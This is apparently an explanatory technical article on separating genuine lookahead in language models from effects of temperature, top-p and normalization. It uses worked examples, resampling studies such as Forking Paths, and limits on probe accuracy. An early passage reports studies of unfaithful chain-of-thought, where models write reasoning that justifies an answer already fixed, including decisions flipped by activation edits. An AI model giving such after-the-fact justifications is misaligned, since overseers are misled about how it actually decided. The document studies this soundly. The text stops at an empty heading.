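# Separating genuine lookahead in language models from artifacts of sampling and decoding

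## Two explanations of text that heads for an answer

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, one token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Yet the text often seems to head toward a particular ending, such as the rhyme in a line of verse or the option that a few sentences of argument support. Researchers have several methods for testing whether a model represents such an ending in advance or reaches it without doing so.

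One question in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. The options, "yes" and "no", are labeled (A) and (B) in random order. The prompt calls for reasoning before the answer and ends with "Let's think step by step:". Suppose (A) means yes. The model writes that Mbappé is a footballer, that going in studs up is a kind of tackle, and that the sentence therefore makes sense. Then it writes "The best answer is: (A)".

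One explanation is lookahead, meaning that the model's internal activations already represented the answer by the time it had read the question, and that this representation influenced the sentences in between. The target is the later token, word or answer that the text seems to head for. The other explanation is that the question made a sentence about football likely, that sentence made one about tackles likely, and the two together made "(A)" far more probable than "(B)". This doesn't require an early representation of the answer. The procedure that picks tokens may also make the text more likely to head for the answer, a possibility that a reader raised in a 2023 comment on the forum post *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*.

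If an early representation of the answer shapes the sentences that follow, the written reasoning may justify a choice instead of producing it, and checking that reasoning reveals little about how the model decided. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of this in *Therefore I am. I Think*. When they altered hidden activations to flip a model's decision about calling a software tool, the model often wrote reasoning that rationalized the flipped decision.

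### How a model generates text

The prefix is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Getting from the prefix to the next token takes five steps.

1. The model turns each token of the prefix into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on that position and the ones before it. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small recent model, each hidden state has 2,560 numbers.
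3. From the last layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits.
4. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary.
5. A decoding rule picks one token. The software adds it to the prefix and returns to step 1, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

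*Future Lens* (2023), an early attempt to predict later tokens from a single hidden state, writes the first four steps as one function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the text. The model distribution is the set of these probabilities, for both next tokens and whole texts, before any decoding rule changes them.

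In step 2, the hidden state at the colon after "step by step" depends only on that position and earlier ones, so it doesn't change as the model continues writing. A representation of "yes" at that colon would therefore be available to the model during every sentence that follows, though the model might not use it.

The simplest decoding rule is greedy choice, which always takes the most probable token. Other rules draw a token at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities. Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

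P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likeliest tokens, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). It sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set of most likely ones whose probabilities sum to at least p. It then divides those probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one, and draws a token from the set. The set is smaller when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual values of p.

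For a vocabulary of just three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the rules work out as follows.

| Decoding rule | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 (model distribution) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9, T = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 |

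Many systems combine temperature with top-p, and the order in which they are applied can change which tokens survive. The formula in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) applies top-p to the model's own probabilities, then applies the temperature to the surviving tokens. Some software applies the temperature first. With T = 2 and p = 0.9, the third token is removed if top-p comes first but kept if temperature comes first, because the probabilities of the top two tokens then add up to only 0.813.

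### Where chance enters

Steps 1 to 4 are deterministic. For a fixed prompt, the hidden states at every prompt position are the same in every run, so runs can start to differ only when the decoding rule samples a token.

Real systems depart from this slightly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models can give varying outputs even at temperature 0. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can change with the other requests a server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can decide between them. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 32-bit arithmetic brings the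 variation close to zero. The variation makes it harder to repeat an experiment exactly, but it does not give the hidden states any information about later random draws.

If we sample 100 answers to the Mbappé question at temperature 0.7, the setting that Cox and colleagues used, 70 runs might end in (A) and 30 in (B). The hidden state at the colon is the same in all 100 runs. It can encode that (A) is more likely, and even that its chance is about 0.7, but not which runs will end in (B), because that depends on random draws that haven't happened yet. The answer probability is the chance that a text continued from a given prefix under a stated decoding rule ends in the target. Under random sampling, the state at the end of the prompt can fix only this probability.

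This limits how accurate any probe can be. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a later answer, from hidden states. At the colon, it must make the same prediction in all 100 runs, so its accuracy on this question can't exceed 70 percent. Across a set of questions, the long-run limit is the probability of the more likely answer, averaged over the questions. That limit is 95 percent if every question has a 95 percent favorite, and 55 percent if every favorite has a probability of 55 percent. So a very high score on sampled answers means, first of all, that the prompts had already made one answer much more likely than the other for most questions.

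Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the prompt determines the whole text, including the final answer. This doesn't mean that the first hidden state already contains the answer. In long division, the dividend and divisor determine the last digit of the result before anyone has worked it out.

A model can also write text with a consistent direction when nothing in the prompt favors one. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) uses movie reviews as an example. An ordinary model trained on positive and negative reviews will write both kinds without first selecting one. It generates some words, infers from them whether the review is positive or negative, and continues accordingly.

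In Fleuret's small mathematical version of this, someone tosses a coin in secret and then writes a string of digits. Each digit copies the coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails) but is wrong with some small probability, say 0.1. A model trained on such strings generates new ones without a coin. It gives 0 and 1 each a probability of 0.5 for the first digit. If the first digit is 1, the coin behind such a string would have been heads with probability 0.9, so the chance of a second 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two 1s the chance of another is 0.89, and with more 1s it approaches but never passes 0.9. The finished strings have exactly the same distribution as strings written from a real toss, so nobody could tell from the strings alone that there was no toss.

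However, to get these probabilities right, the model has to keep a running estimate of which way the string is going, and a probe may find that estimate in the hidden states after the first digit. The estimate influences the digits that follow, but the model inferred it from that first digit, which was sampled at random, and there was no estimate to find at the start of the string. Whether a representation came "early" therefore has to be judged at a particular position in the text.

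Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, found something similar in a real model by resampling the reasoning of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, from many points. In a question about the price of a book, the single token "loss" shifted the distribution over final answers sharply from the correct "3% profit" to "3% loss". On ten algebra questions, they also trained probes to predict that distribution from hidden states partway through the reasoning. The prediction error (a KL divergence, where zero is perfect) was 0.11, against 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. With hidden states from a different model reading the same text, the error was 0.19. So most of the predictive information was available to any capable model reading the text, and Llama's own states added a little more. With only ten questions, it is unclear how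 far this carries over to new ones.

### Predictable, represented, used

People often shift from one claim about lookahead to a stronger one. The weakest claim is that someone could predict the target from the prefix (the text so far) alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

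A stronger claim is that some hidden state represents the target in a form that a probe can read out. But the hidden states of a deterministic model contain nothing that was not in its input, as Sion (2026) stresses in *Before the Choice*, so a probe may be piecing the target together from traces of the prompt. Comparing the probe with a predictor that never sees the hidden states tests for this. When Sion tried to decode the paths that a model had not chosen in a small symbolic world, the probe had a paired accuracy of 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice.

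Even a probe that beats its baseline may be detecting something other than its intended target. A model that reasons through several candidate answers has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its hidden state must carry the information needed to write it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes for the next candidate named and for the final answer, and applied both at the token before a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, on a synthetic reasoning task, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6 percent of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1 percent of the time, hardly above the 18.6 percent expected by chance. If the next candidate had also been the final answer, the first probe's accuracy could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model had already decided. In another model on another task, however,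 Han and colleagues could decode the final answer more strongly than the next candidate named.

The strongest of these claims is that the model uses the representation, so that changing it would change what the model writes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, observes that early work largely took this for granted. The claim often fails. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and for some models a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. They then used activation patching to replace the hidden states at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Other positions may also have held relevant information, but what the probe had found was evidently not enough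 to determine the animal.

The reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer states flipped the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from those states. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has no representation of the probe's target.

### Forward and backward planning

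Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two ways a model can use an early representation of a target word. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce the target later. In backward planning, it causes the model to write intermediate tokens that prepare for the target. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" would do both if it led the model to write "an" instead of "a" and then "accountant".

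Forward planning can occur without backward planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would probably have written the intervening word, "is", whatever the capital was called. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) give a measurable condition for backward planning, which succeeds when the intermediate tokens make the target more likely.

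If the model used only forward planning on the Mbappé question, it would represent "yes" at the colon and print "(A)" at the end, but the sentences about tackles would be much the same without that representation. If it also used backward planning, it would have written those sentences partly because they lead to "(A)". Only the second case is lookahead, because lookahead requires the planned answer to influence the tokens in between.

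## How temperature and top-p sampling push text toward an answer

A model can give the same answer every time without either kind of planning. Decoding rules favor the most likely tokens at each step, which over many steps can turn a modest preference into a near-certain answer.

### Removing the unlikely token

Suppose a model writes an argument in ten steps. At each step it continues the argument with probability 0.92 and departs from it with probability 0.08, for instance by writing "However". These probabilities stay the same whatever the text already contains. After the tenth step, the model writes A if the text contains no departure, and B otherwise. A program using only these two fixed probabilities could write the ten steps, so they don't require any representation of A.

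Plain sampling means drawing tokens from the model distribution itself, at temperature 1 and with no tokens removed. To end in A, the text then has to get through ten independent chances to depart:

P(A) = 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

So 43 percent of the texts end in A and 57 percent in B. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, every text ends in A, even though B is still the likelier answer under the model distribution. At each of the ten steps, the continuing token has a probability of 0.92, which is above 0.9, so top-p keeps only that token and rescales its probability to 1. If the argument had 100 steps, plain sampling would produce A about once in 4,200 texts, and top-p would still produce it every time.

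Raising the threshold to p = 0.95 means the continuing token no longer reaches it, so top-p keeps both tokens and A falls back to 43 percent. Adding a temperature of 0.7 raises the probability of continuing to 0.97. If the software applies the temperature first, top-p at 0.95 then removes the departing token and A becomes certain. If it applies top-p first, both tokens survive, and the temperature alone brings A to 74 percent. According to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026), the Transformers software library applies temperature first by default, while llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, applies truncation (the removal of unlikely tokens, as in top-p) first.

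Chen and Wang studied the same mechanism in real models that repeat a span of text. The chance that such a loop continues is the product of the probabilities of continuing it at each token. For p above one half, top-p makes the next token of the loop certain exactly when the model gives it a probability of at least p. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short spans up to 200 times in the prefixes given to eleven open models, and calculated whether each decoding rule left any chance of escaping the loop. With top-p at 0.9, escape was impossible during the last ten repetitions for between 71 and 100 percent of the spans, depending on the model. With plain sampling, it was always possible. The model in the ten-step example is memoryless, but in these models the probability of continuing a loop rises steeply over the first few repetitions.

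The decoding rule can also make a probe look better, because a probe's maximum accuracy depends on how likely the favored answer is. Suppose that half the prompts swap the letters, so that a text with no departure ends in B and any other text ends in A. At the end of the prompt, a probe's maximum accuracy is 57 percent under plain sampling and 100 percent under top-p at 0.9, although the hidden states are the same.

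### Strengthening a slight preference

Top-p at 0.9 has no effect when there are only two options and neither comes close to the threshold. Suppose that a text has three steps, that each leans toward A with probability 0.6 and toward B with probability 0.4, and that the majority decides the answer. A wins if all three steps or any two of them favor it:

P(A) = 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them. The chance that a step leans toward A becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.692, and the chance of a majority for A rises from 65 to 77 percent:

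P(A) = 0.692³ + 3 × 0.692² × 0.308 ≈ 0.774

Here too, the steps are independent, and the model does not need to represent the majority until it writes the answer.

| Decoding rule | Ten-step text ends in A | Three-step majority is A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 43% | 65% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 43% | 65% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 100% | 65% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 74% | 71% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.95 | 100% | 71% |
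| Temperature 0.5 | 93% | 77% |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 100% |

### Rescaling each step or whole texts

Top-p and temperature change the probabilities at each step and rescale them to sum to one before the next step, which is called local normalization. Global normalization makes the same changes at each step but rescales only once, over all complete texts.

Write f for the change that a decoding rule makes before rescaling. For temperature, f raises each probability to the power 1/T. For top-p, f leaves the surviving tokens alone and sets the others to zero. For a text w with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, three quantities are needed:

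- F(w) = Π f(wₜ), the product of the changed probabilities along the text
- Zₜ(w) = Σ f(v), the total at step t over all tokens v in the vocabulary, given the prefix that w has at that step
- C(w) = Π Zₜ(w), the product of these step totals along the text

The two kinds of normalization then give

P_local(w) = F(w) / C(w)

P_global(w) = F(w) / Σ F(u), where the sum runs over all texts u

The global denominator is the same for every text, so it cancels out when we compare two texts. The local denominator depends on the text:

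P_local(w) / P_local(u) = [F(w) / F(u)] × [C(u) / C(w)]

Local rescaling changes the relative odds of whole texts because of the last factor. A text gains probability relative to others at each step where the total is small. The total is small when top-p removes more probability, or when a low temperature is applied to probability spread over many tokens.

In both worked examples, the step totals don't depend on the prefix. They are 0.92 for the ten-step text under top-p at 0.9 and 0.52 for the majority vote at temperature 0.5. C is therefore the same for every text, and local and global normalization give identical results. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for temperature, the two normalizations agree only if C is the same for every text. In a real model, the step totals vary with the prefix.

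A two-token example shows what happens then. It adapts one by Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, with the numbers changed to sum to one. A model starts its reply with "Yes" (probability 0.4) or "No" (0.6). After "Yes" it always writes "indeed". After "No" it writes "way" or "thanks" with equal probability. At temperature 0.5, the results are:

| Text | Model distribution | Local normalization | Global normalization |
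|---|---|---|---|
| Yes indeed | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.471 |
| No way | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| No thanks | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |

"Yes indeed" is the most likely text under the model distribution but the least likely with local normalization. The second-step total is 1 after "Yes" and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 after "No", and dividing by 0.5 doubles the weight of each text that starts with "No". The probability of a "No" answer is 60 percent under the model distribution, 69 percent with local normalization and 53 percent with global normalization. Ordinary temperature sampling normalizes locally, so it favors the more likely first token, while global normalization (which gives the power distribution) favors the most likely complete text.

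In a later paper with the same main title, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) show that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens. Kempton and Burrell (2025) found in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* that at a temperature of 0.86, local normalization changed the relative odds by a factor of at least 392 for half of the pairs of 100-token texts. Top-p distorted the odds much less. With p = 0.9, every step total lies between 0.9 and 1, so a single step can shift the odds between two texts by a factor of at most 1.11. Over 100 steps, that could still compound to a factor of about 38,000, but only if top-p removed a tenth of the probability at every step of one text and none at any step of the other.

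None of this is planning by the decoding rule. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) points out that temperature rescales each step independently, without accounting for how a token affects the likelihood of later ones. If a token's chance of being sampled does depend on what would follow it, that dependence must already be in the model's next-token probabilities.

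### An experiment with local and global decoding

In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how local normalization affects generated text. They compared local and global versions of top-p and of top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, on four small open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The local and global versions remove the same tokens, so any difference between them comes from the rescaling.

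Sampling directly from the global version would require a sum over all possible texts, so Gareev and colleagues approximated it with independent Metropolis–Hastings. They generated a text with ordinary local decoding, drew another in the same way, and decided at random whether to replace the first with the second. The probability of replacement was C(new) / C(current), capped at 1. They repeated this for 500 rounds and kept the final text. For each model and setting, they collected 200 texts of up to 512 tokens, all generated without a prompt.

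The global versions did worse in most configurations. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, with higher scores indicating a closer resemblance. With top-p at 0.9, the largest model scored 0.507 with local normalization and 0.110 with global normalization. With no truncation, the scores were 0.587 and 0.534, a difference due only to chance because the two versions are then the same distribution. The globally decoded texts were also shorter and more repetitive.

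Gareev and colleagues suggest that local normalization raises the probability of long texts because it divides by a total below one at every step. Repetitive loops gain little from this and more varied texts gain more, because top-p or top-k removes almost nothing when the next token is nearly certain. Local normalization therefore makes loops less likely relative to other texts, even though top-p can make a loop inescapable once it has started.

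This result helps explain why decoding software can reasonably rescale at each step. It is weaker evidence about answers, because the models were not responding to questions and a MAUVE score does not measure what conclusion a text reaches. Its bearing on quality is also debatable. Kempton and Burrell, whose measurements suggest serious distortion, attribute the apparent conflict with their work partly to text length and to what MAUVE measures.

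### What greedy decoding leaves in place

Greedy decoding removes randomness from an experiment but not the effect of the decoding rule, because it favors locally likely tokens as strongly as possible. In the ten-step example, it always produces A, although the model distribution gives B a probability of 57 percent.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small its lead. If one token has a probability of 0.3 and the next best has 0.29, greedy decoding picks the first every time. By contrast, top-p sampling at 0.9 makes a token certain only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.9.

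Greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable text. Kempton and Burrell prove that as the temperature approaches zero, local normalization leads to greedy decoding, while global normalization leads to the single most probable text. In the two-token example, greedy decoding starts with "No" and produces a text with probability 0.3, even though "Yes indeed" has probability 0.4.

### When the decoding rule is a plausible explanation

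The worked examples show that decoding can pull text strongly toward an answer, but not that it usually does. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the effect of changing the truncation rule. At a given step, most such rules keep the top part of the same ranked list of tokens, so one rule's set always contains the other's. Two rules can therefore use the same random draws and produce identical text until a draw picks a token that only one of them keeps. The probability that this happens before the text ends is an upper limit on how much switching rules can change the frequency of any outcome.

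When the ten-step example switches from plain sampling to top-p at 0.9, this limit is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57, exactly the rise from 43 to 100 percent. In long texts the limit is usually close to 1, so it rules out very little. Khanbayov and Kurban compared top-p at 0.95 with min-p, which keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as likely as the top one. On school math problems, 93.5 percent of the paired texts from a small Qwen model had diverged within 1,024 tokens.

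The wording changed in almost every text, but the answers were about as accurate. In the eight comparisons where Khanbayov and Kurban measured both, the difference in accuracy was at most 2.4 percent of the calculated limit, or less than 2.5 percentage points. Opposite shifts on individual questions can cancel out in an average like this, so the decoding rule may still have affected the answer in any particular case. But the small difference is a reason not to assume that truncation is responsible whenever a text moves toward an answer.

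Part of the reason may be that some models already give so little probability to alternative tokens that a decoding rule has little to remove. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the effective number of choices for the next token, meaning the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant typically cut this number by a factor of two to five. At the start of a reply, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. The number also tended to drop as a text went on, in both raw and assistant models, because the earlier text narrowed what could follow.

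These estimates come from sampling at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, so truncation accounts for some of the concentration. A step like the one in the ten-step example counts as about 1.3 choices before top-p and one choice after it. Even at temperature 1, top-p or top-k may still restrict which tokens can be sampled. Developers often recommend both a lower temperature and truncation, such as a temperature of 0.6 and top-p at 0.9 for the Llama model in Chen and Wang's experiments.

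The most direct test is to turn both adjustments off and generate the texts again. Chen and Wang did this with prompts for structured output such as tables and lists. They generated 360 texts per setting, with a limit of 3,000 tokens, and counted the texts that were stuck in a loop at the limit.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
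| Plain sampling | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation alone made only a modest difference, because at temperature 0.6 the chance of leaving a loop could still be tiny. With plain sampling, the Llama model no longer looped to the limit, so its loops depended on the decoding settings. The Qwen model still looped to the limit in 24 texts, and neither truncation nor a lowered temperature can explain those loops.

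The same test applies to a suspected case of lookahead. If a pull toward an answer disappears under plain sampling, the decoding rule was contributing to it. The model may still have represented the answer early, because the hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same under every decoding rule, and a few unlikely tokens can lead the text away from an answer the model had represented.

If the pull persists under plain sampling at temperature 1, truncation cannot be the cause, and the explanation must lie in the model's distribution. That explanation need not involve lookahead. If a majority vote over 25 independent steps instead of three decides the answer, and each step favors A with probability 0.6, plain sampling produces A 85 percent of the time.

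## Measuring by resampling when an answer becomes likely

If a pull toward an answer persists under plain sampling, researchers can look for where in the text it begins by resampling, which doesn't require access to hidden states. A researcher cuts a finished text at some position, has the model write many new continuations from there, and records the share that end in each answer. If 30 out of 100 continuations end in (A), the answer probability for (A) at that position is about 30 percent. Repeating this at every position gives a curve of the answer probability over the course of the text.

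### Forking Paths Analysis

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a procedure called Forking Paths Analysis. It starts from a single response to a prompt, the base path. At each position, the researchers take every token that the model gave a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten tokens. They append each one to the text before that position and sample 30 continuations. Another language model then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

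Write x for the prefix before position t, w for a possible next token and s for a continuation after it. R is a list with a 1 for the answer that a text reaches and a 0 for every other answer. The outcome distribution, meaning the probabilities of all the final answers, is then

o(t, w) = Σ P(s | x, w) R(x, w, s), where the sum runs over all continuations s

o(t) = Σ P(w | x) o(t, w), where the sum runs over all next tokens w

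The upper formula applies once w is in the text, and the lower one applies just before w is added. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and leads to (A) 90 percent of the time, and the only alternative leads to (A) 20 percent of the time, the probability of (A) before either token is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. With sampled continuations, the share that reach each answer estimates o(t, w) without any weighting, because more likely continuations are sampled more often.

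Bigelow and colleagues looked for forking tokens, where swapping one token for a likely alternative sharply changes the outcome distribution. They fitted each curve with straight segments and tested whether a fit with at least one sudden break explained the curve much better than a fit with none. They used GPT-3.5 and 30 questions for most tasks. Each base path took about a million tokens to analyze.

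| Task | What the model had to do | Texts with a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Answer a yes-or-no symbolic puzzle | 0% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice math problems | 30% |
| GSM8k | Solve math word problems | 27% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |

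In one HotpotQA question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34. There the model falsely wrote that the actress born on June 19, 1972 was Mia Sara, and the outcome distribution collapsed to her. This shift is not very surprising, because the model had written the answer's name. But in a math problem about electricity use, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

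Bigelow and colleagues also calculated the chance of generating a whole text without sampling any token that shifted the outcome distribution by more than a set threshold. With a fairly large threshold, the average chance ranged from 13 percent for MMLU to 33 percent for AQuA. Individually unlikely forks add up over a long text, as the ten small chances to depart do in the ten-step example.

"Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation" suggests that unexpected forks may mean models settle the outcome as they sample each token, rather than planning a response. A person who says "Billy woke up in a hole" when they meant "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to match, but a language model might. A fork shows that the text before it had not settled the answer, but the model could still have been favoring one. GPT-3.5 might have represented Robin Tunney as the leading answer before token 34 and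 then followed the name that sampling produced. Where there was no sudden change, the model usually favored one answer throughout, which could reflect lookahead or just an easy question.

### Telling forks from sampling noise

With only 30 continuations per estimate, a curve can look jagged even when the underlying probability is constant. If an answer has a probability of 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Adding a nearly certain next token barely changes that probability, but the estimates before and after it typically differ by about 13 points through chance alone.

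Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the jaggedness is noise. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a reasoning model from DeepSeek at every sentence, on 100 MMLU questions with 200 continuations per candidate token, which took 1.77 billion tokens. For some questions they used up to 1,000 continuations. With more continuations, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, and sharp changes remained only at a few forking points. The gap between independent estimates shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, as expected if the differences are sampling noise.

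Bigelow and colleagues used this pattern to make the analysis cheaper:

1. Collect a small number of continuations at each position, or at every few positions.
2. Use an algorithm to find the points where the answer counts change abruptly, and split the text there.
3. Within each segment, average the counts of neighboring positions, giving nearer ones more weight.
4. Choose the settings by checking how well the smoothed curve predicts continuations that were left out.

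When they sampled at every fourth token of the Llama texts, smoothing made 5 continuations about as informative as 25, and 30 about as informative as 100. But the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones at forks that shifted the outcome distribution by at least 0.2, the largest forks, where precision matters most. Sampling at every sixteenth token mostly missed the forks. The method's 90 percent uncertainty intervals contained the reference values only 48 to 64 percent of the time. The method is therefore better suited to finding candidate forks than to measuring them, and measuring a large fork still takes many continuations on each side.

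### The averaging identity

Some features of these curves follow from probability theory alone. Let a(x) be the answer probability at prefix x under one fixed decoding rule, and let q(w | x) be the probability that this rule picks token w next. Then a(x) is the total probability of all continuations that end in the target. We can group those continuations by their first token. The group that starts with w has a total probability of q(w | x) × a(xw), where xw is the prefix with w added, so

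a(x) = Σ q(w | x) a(xw)

The current probability of the answer equals its average after the next token, weighted by each token's probability. If some tokens would raise it, others must lower it enough to balance them. Because this is true at every step, the average curve over many sampled texts is flat, as long as texts that have ended keep their final value of 0 or 1. This holds whether or not the model plans.

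In the ten-step example under plain sampling, the probability of A starts at 0.434. Continuing the argument raises it to 0.472, and departing lowers it to 0. The average is still 0.92 × 0.472 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.434. In a text that ends in A, the probability climbs steadily from 0.434 to 1. If we plot only texts that reached A, we will always see a rise, because we have left out the texts where the probability fell to 0.

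The identity also implies that if the answer probability starts at a, the squared changes along a text add up to a(1 − a) on average, because changes at different steps are uncorrelated. Planning can affect when the curve moves but not this average total, which is about 0.25 in the ten-step example and would be the same for a model that settled the answer with its first token.

### When texts and scores use different rules

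The averaging identity fails if one decoding rule writes the texts and another is used to score them. Suppose that q writes the texts, and that a(x) is now the answer probability under the model distribution p. The average change in the score at the next step is

Σ [q(w | x) − p(w | x)] a(xw)

This is zero when q and p are the same. In the ten-step example with top-p at 0.9, every text continues at every step, and the two scoring methods give very different curves.

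| Steps written | Scored by the model distribution | Scored by top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The score in the middle column rises because top-p keeps removing the 8 percent chance of a departure, while the model distribution still counts the departures that could come later. The rise looks like growing commitment to A, but the program that wrote the texts has only two fixed probabilities. Selecting texts afterward didn't cause the rise either, since all of them end in A.

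Bigelow and colleagues had the same mismatch in their 2026 experiments, where they produced the base path by greedy decoding but sampled the continuations at temperature 1. A sharp fork still reflects a real difference between two prefixes, but part of any gradual rise in the answer's probability along the base path could come from the greedy choices.

Using greedy decoding for the continuations as well would not help. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a greedy continuation from any point in a greedy text reproduces the rest of that text. The curve would therefore be at 1 from the start for any model.

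Zhang and colleagues instead calculated how likely the model was to state each answer immediately. At each position, they took the log probability of "yes", counting a few alternative wordings, and subtracted the same quantity for "no". They counted the model as committed from the first position where this difference favored the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88 percent, and never changed sign afterward. In short tasks with a verdict at the end, Qwen3-4B committed an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its answer was readable, including in cases where the answer was wrong.

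Commitment came roughly 24 to 34 tokens into the response when the task was to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, and after about 5 tokens when it was to compare two sums. The model may have needed to write out more of its working in the parity task. The measure records the answer the model would give if it had to stop at that point, which can differ from the answer the full response is likely to reach. The averaging identity therefore doesn't apply, and the measure can rise just because the model has done more of the calculation.

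### The limit on probes

The limit on a probe's accuracy at the end of the prompt has a counterpart at every later position, because the model computes each hidden state from the prefix alone. Let Y be 1 if the text ends in the target and 0 otherwise, and let g(x) be the probability that a probe assigns to the target. The average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − a)²] + E[(a − g)²]

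The cross term is zero because, for any given prefix, Y averages to a(x). The probe cannot change E[(Y − a)²], which comes from random draws that have not happened yet. The other term is zero only if the probe always gives the true answer probability. So no probe can, on average, predict the sampled answer better than that probability does. The same limit applies to accuracy and to the logarithmic error that researchers often use to train probes.

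A probe can beat the limit by luck on a small test set. If it clearly beats the limit on a large one, the test answers may have leaked into training, or the researchers may have estimated the limit under the wrong decoding rule.

The limit on accuracy rises as a text goes on. In the ten-step example under plain sampling, the best possible accuracy is 57 percent at the start, 78 percent after five steps and 100 percent at the end. Probes should therefore become more accurate later in a text even without lookahead.

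### Resampled outcomes and hidden states

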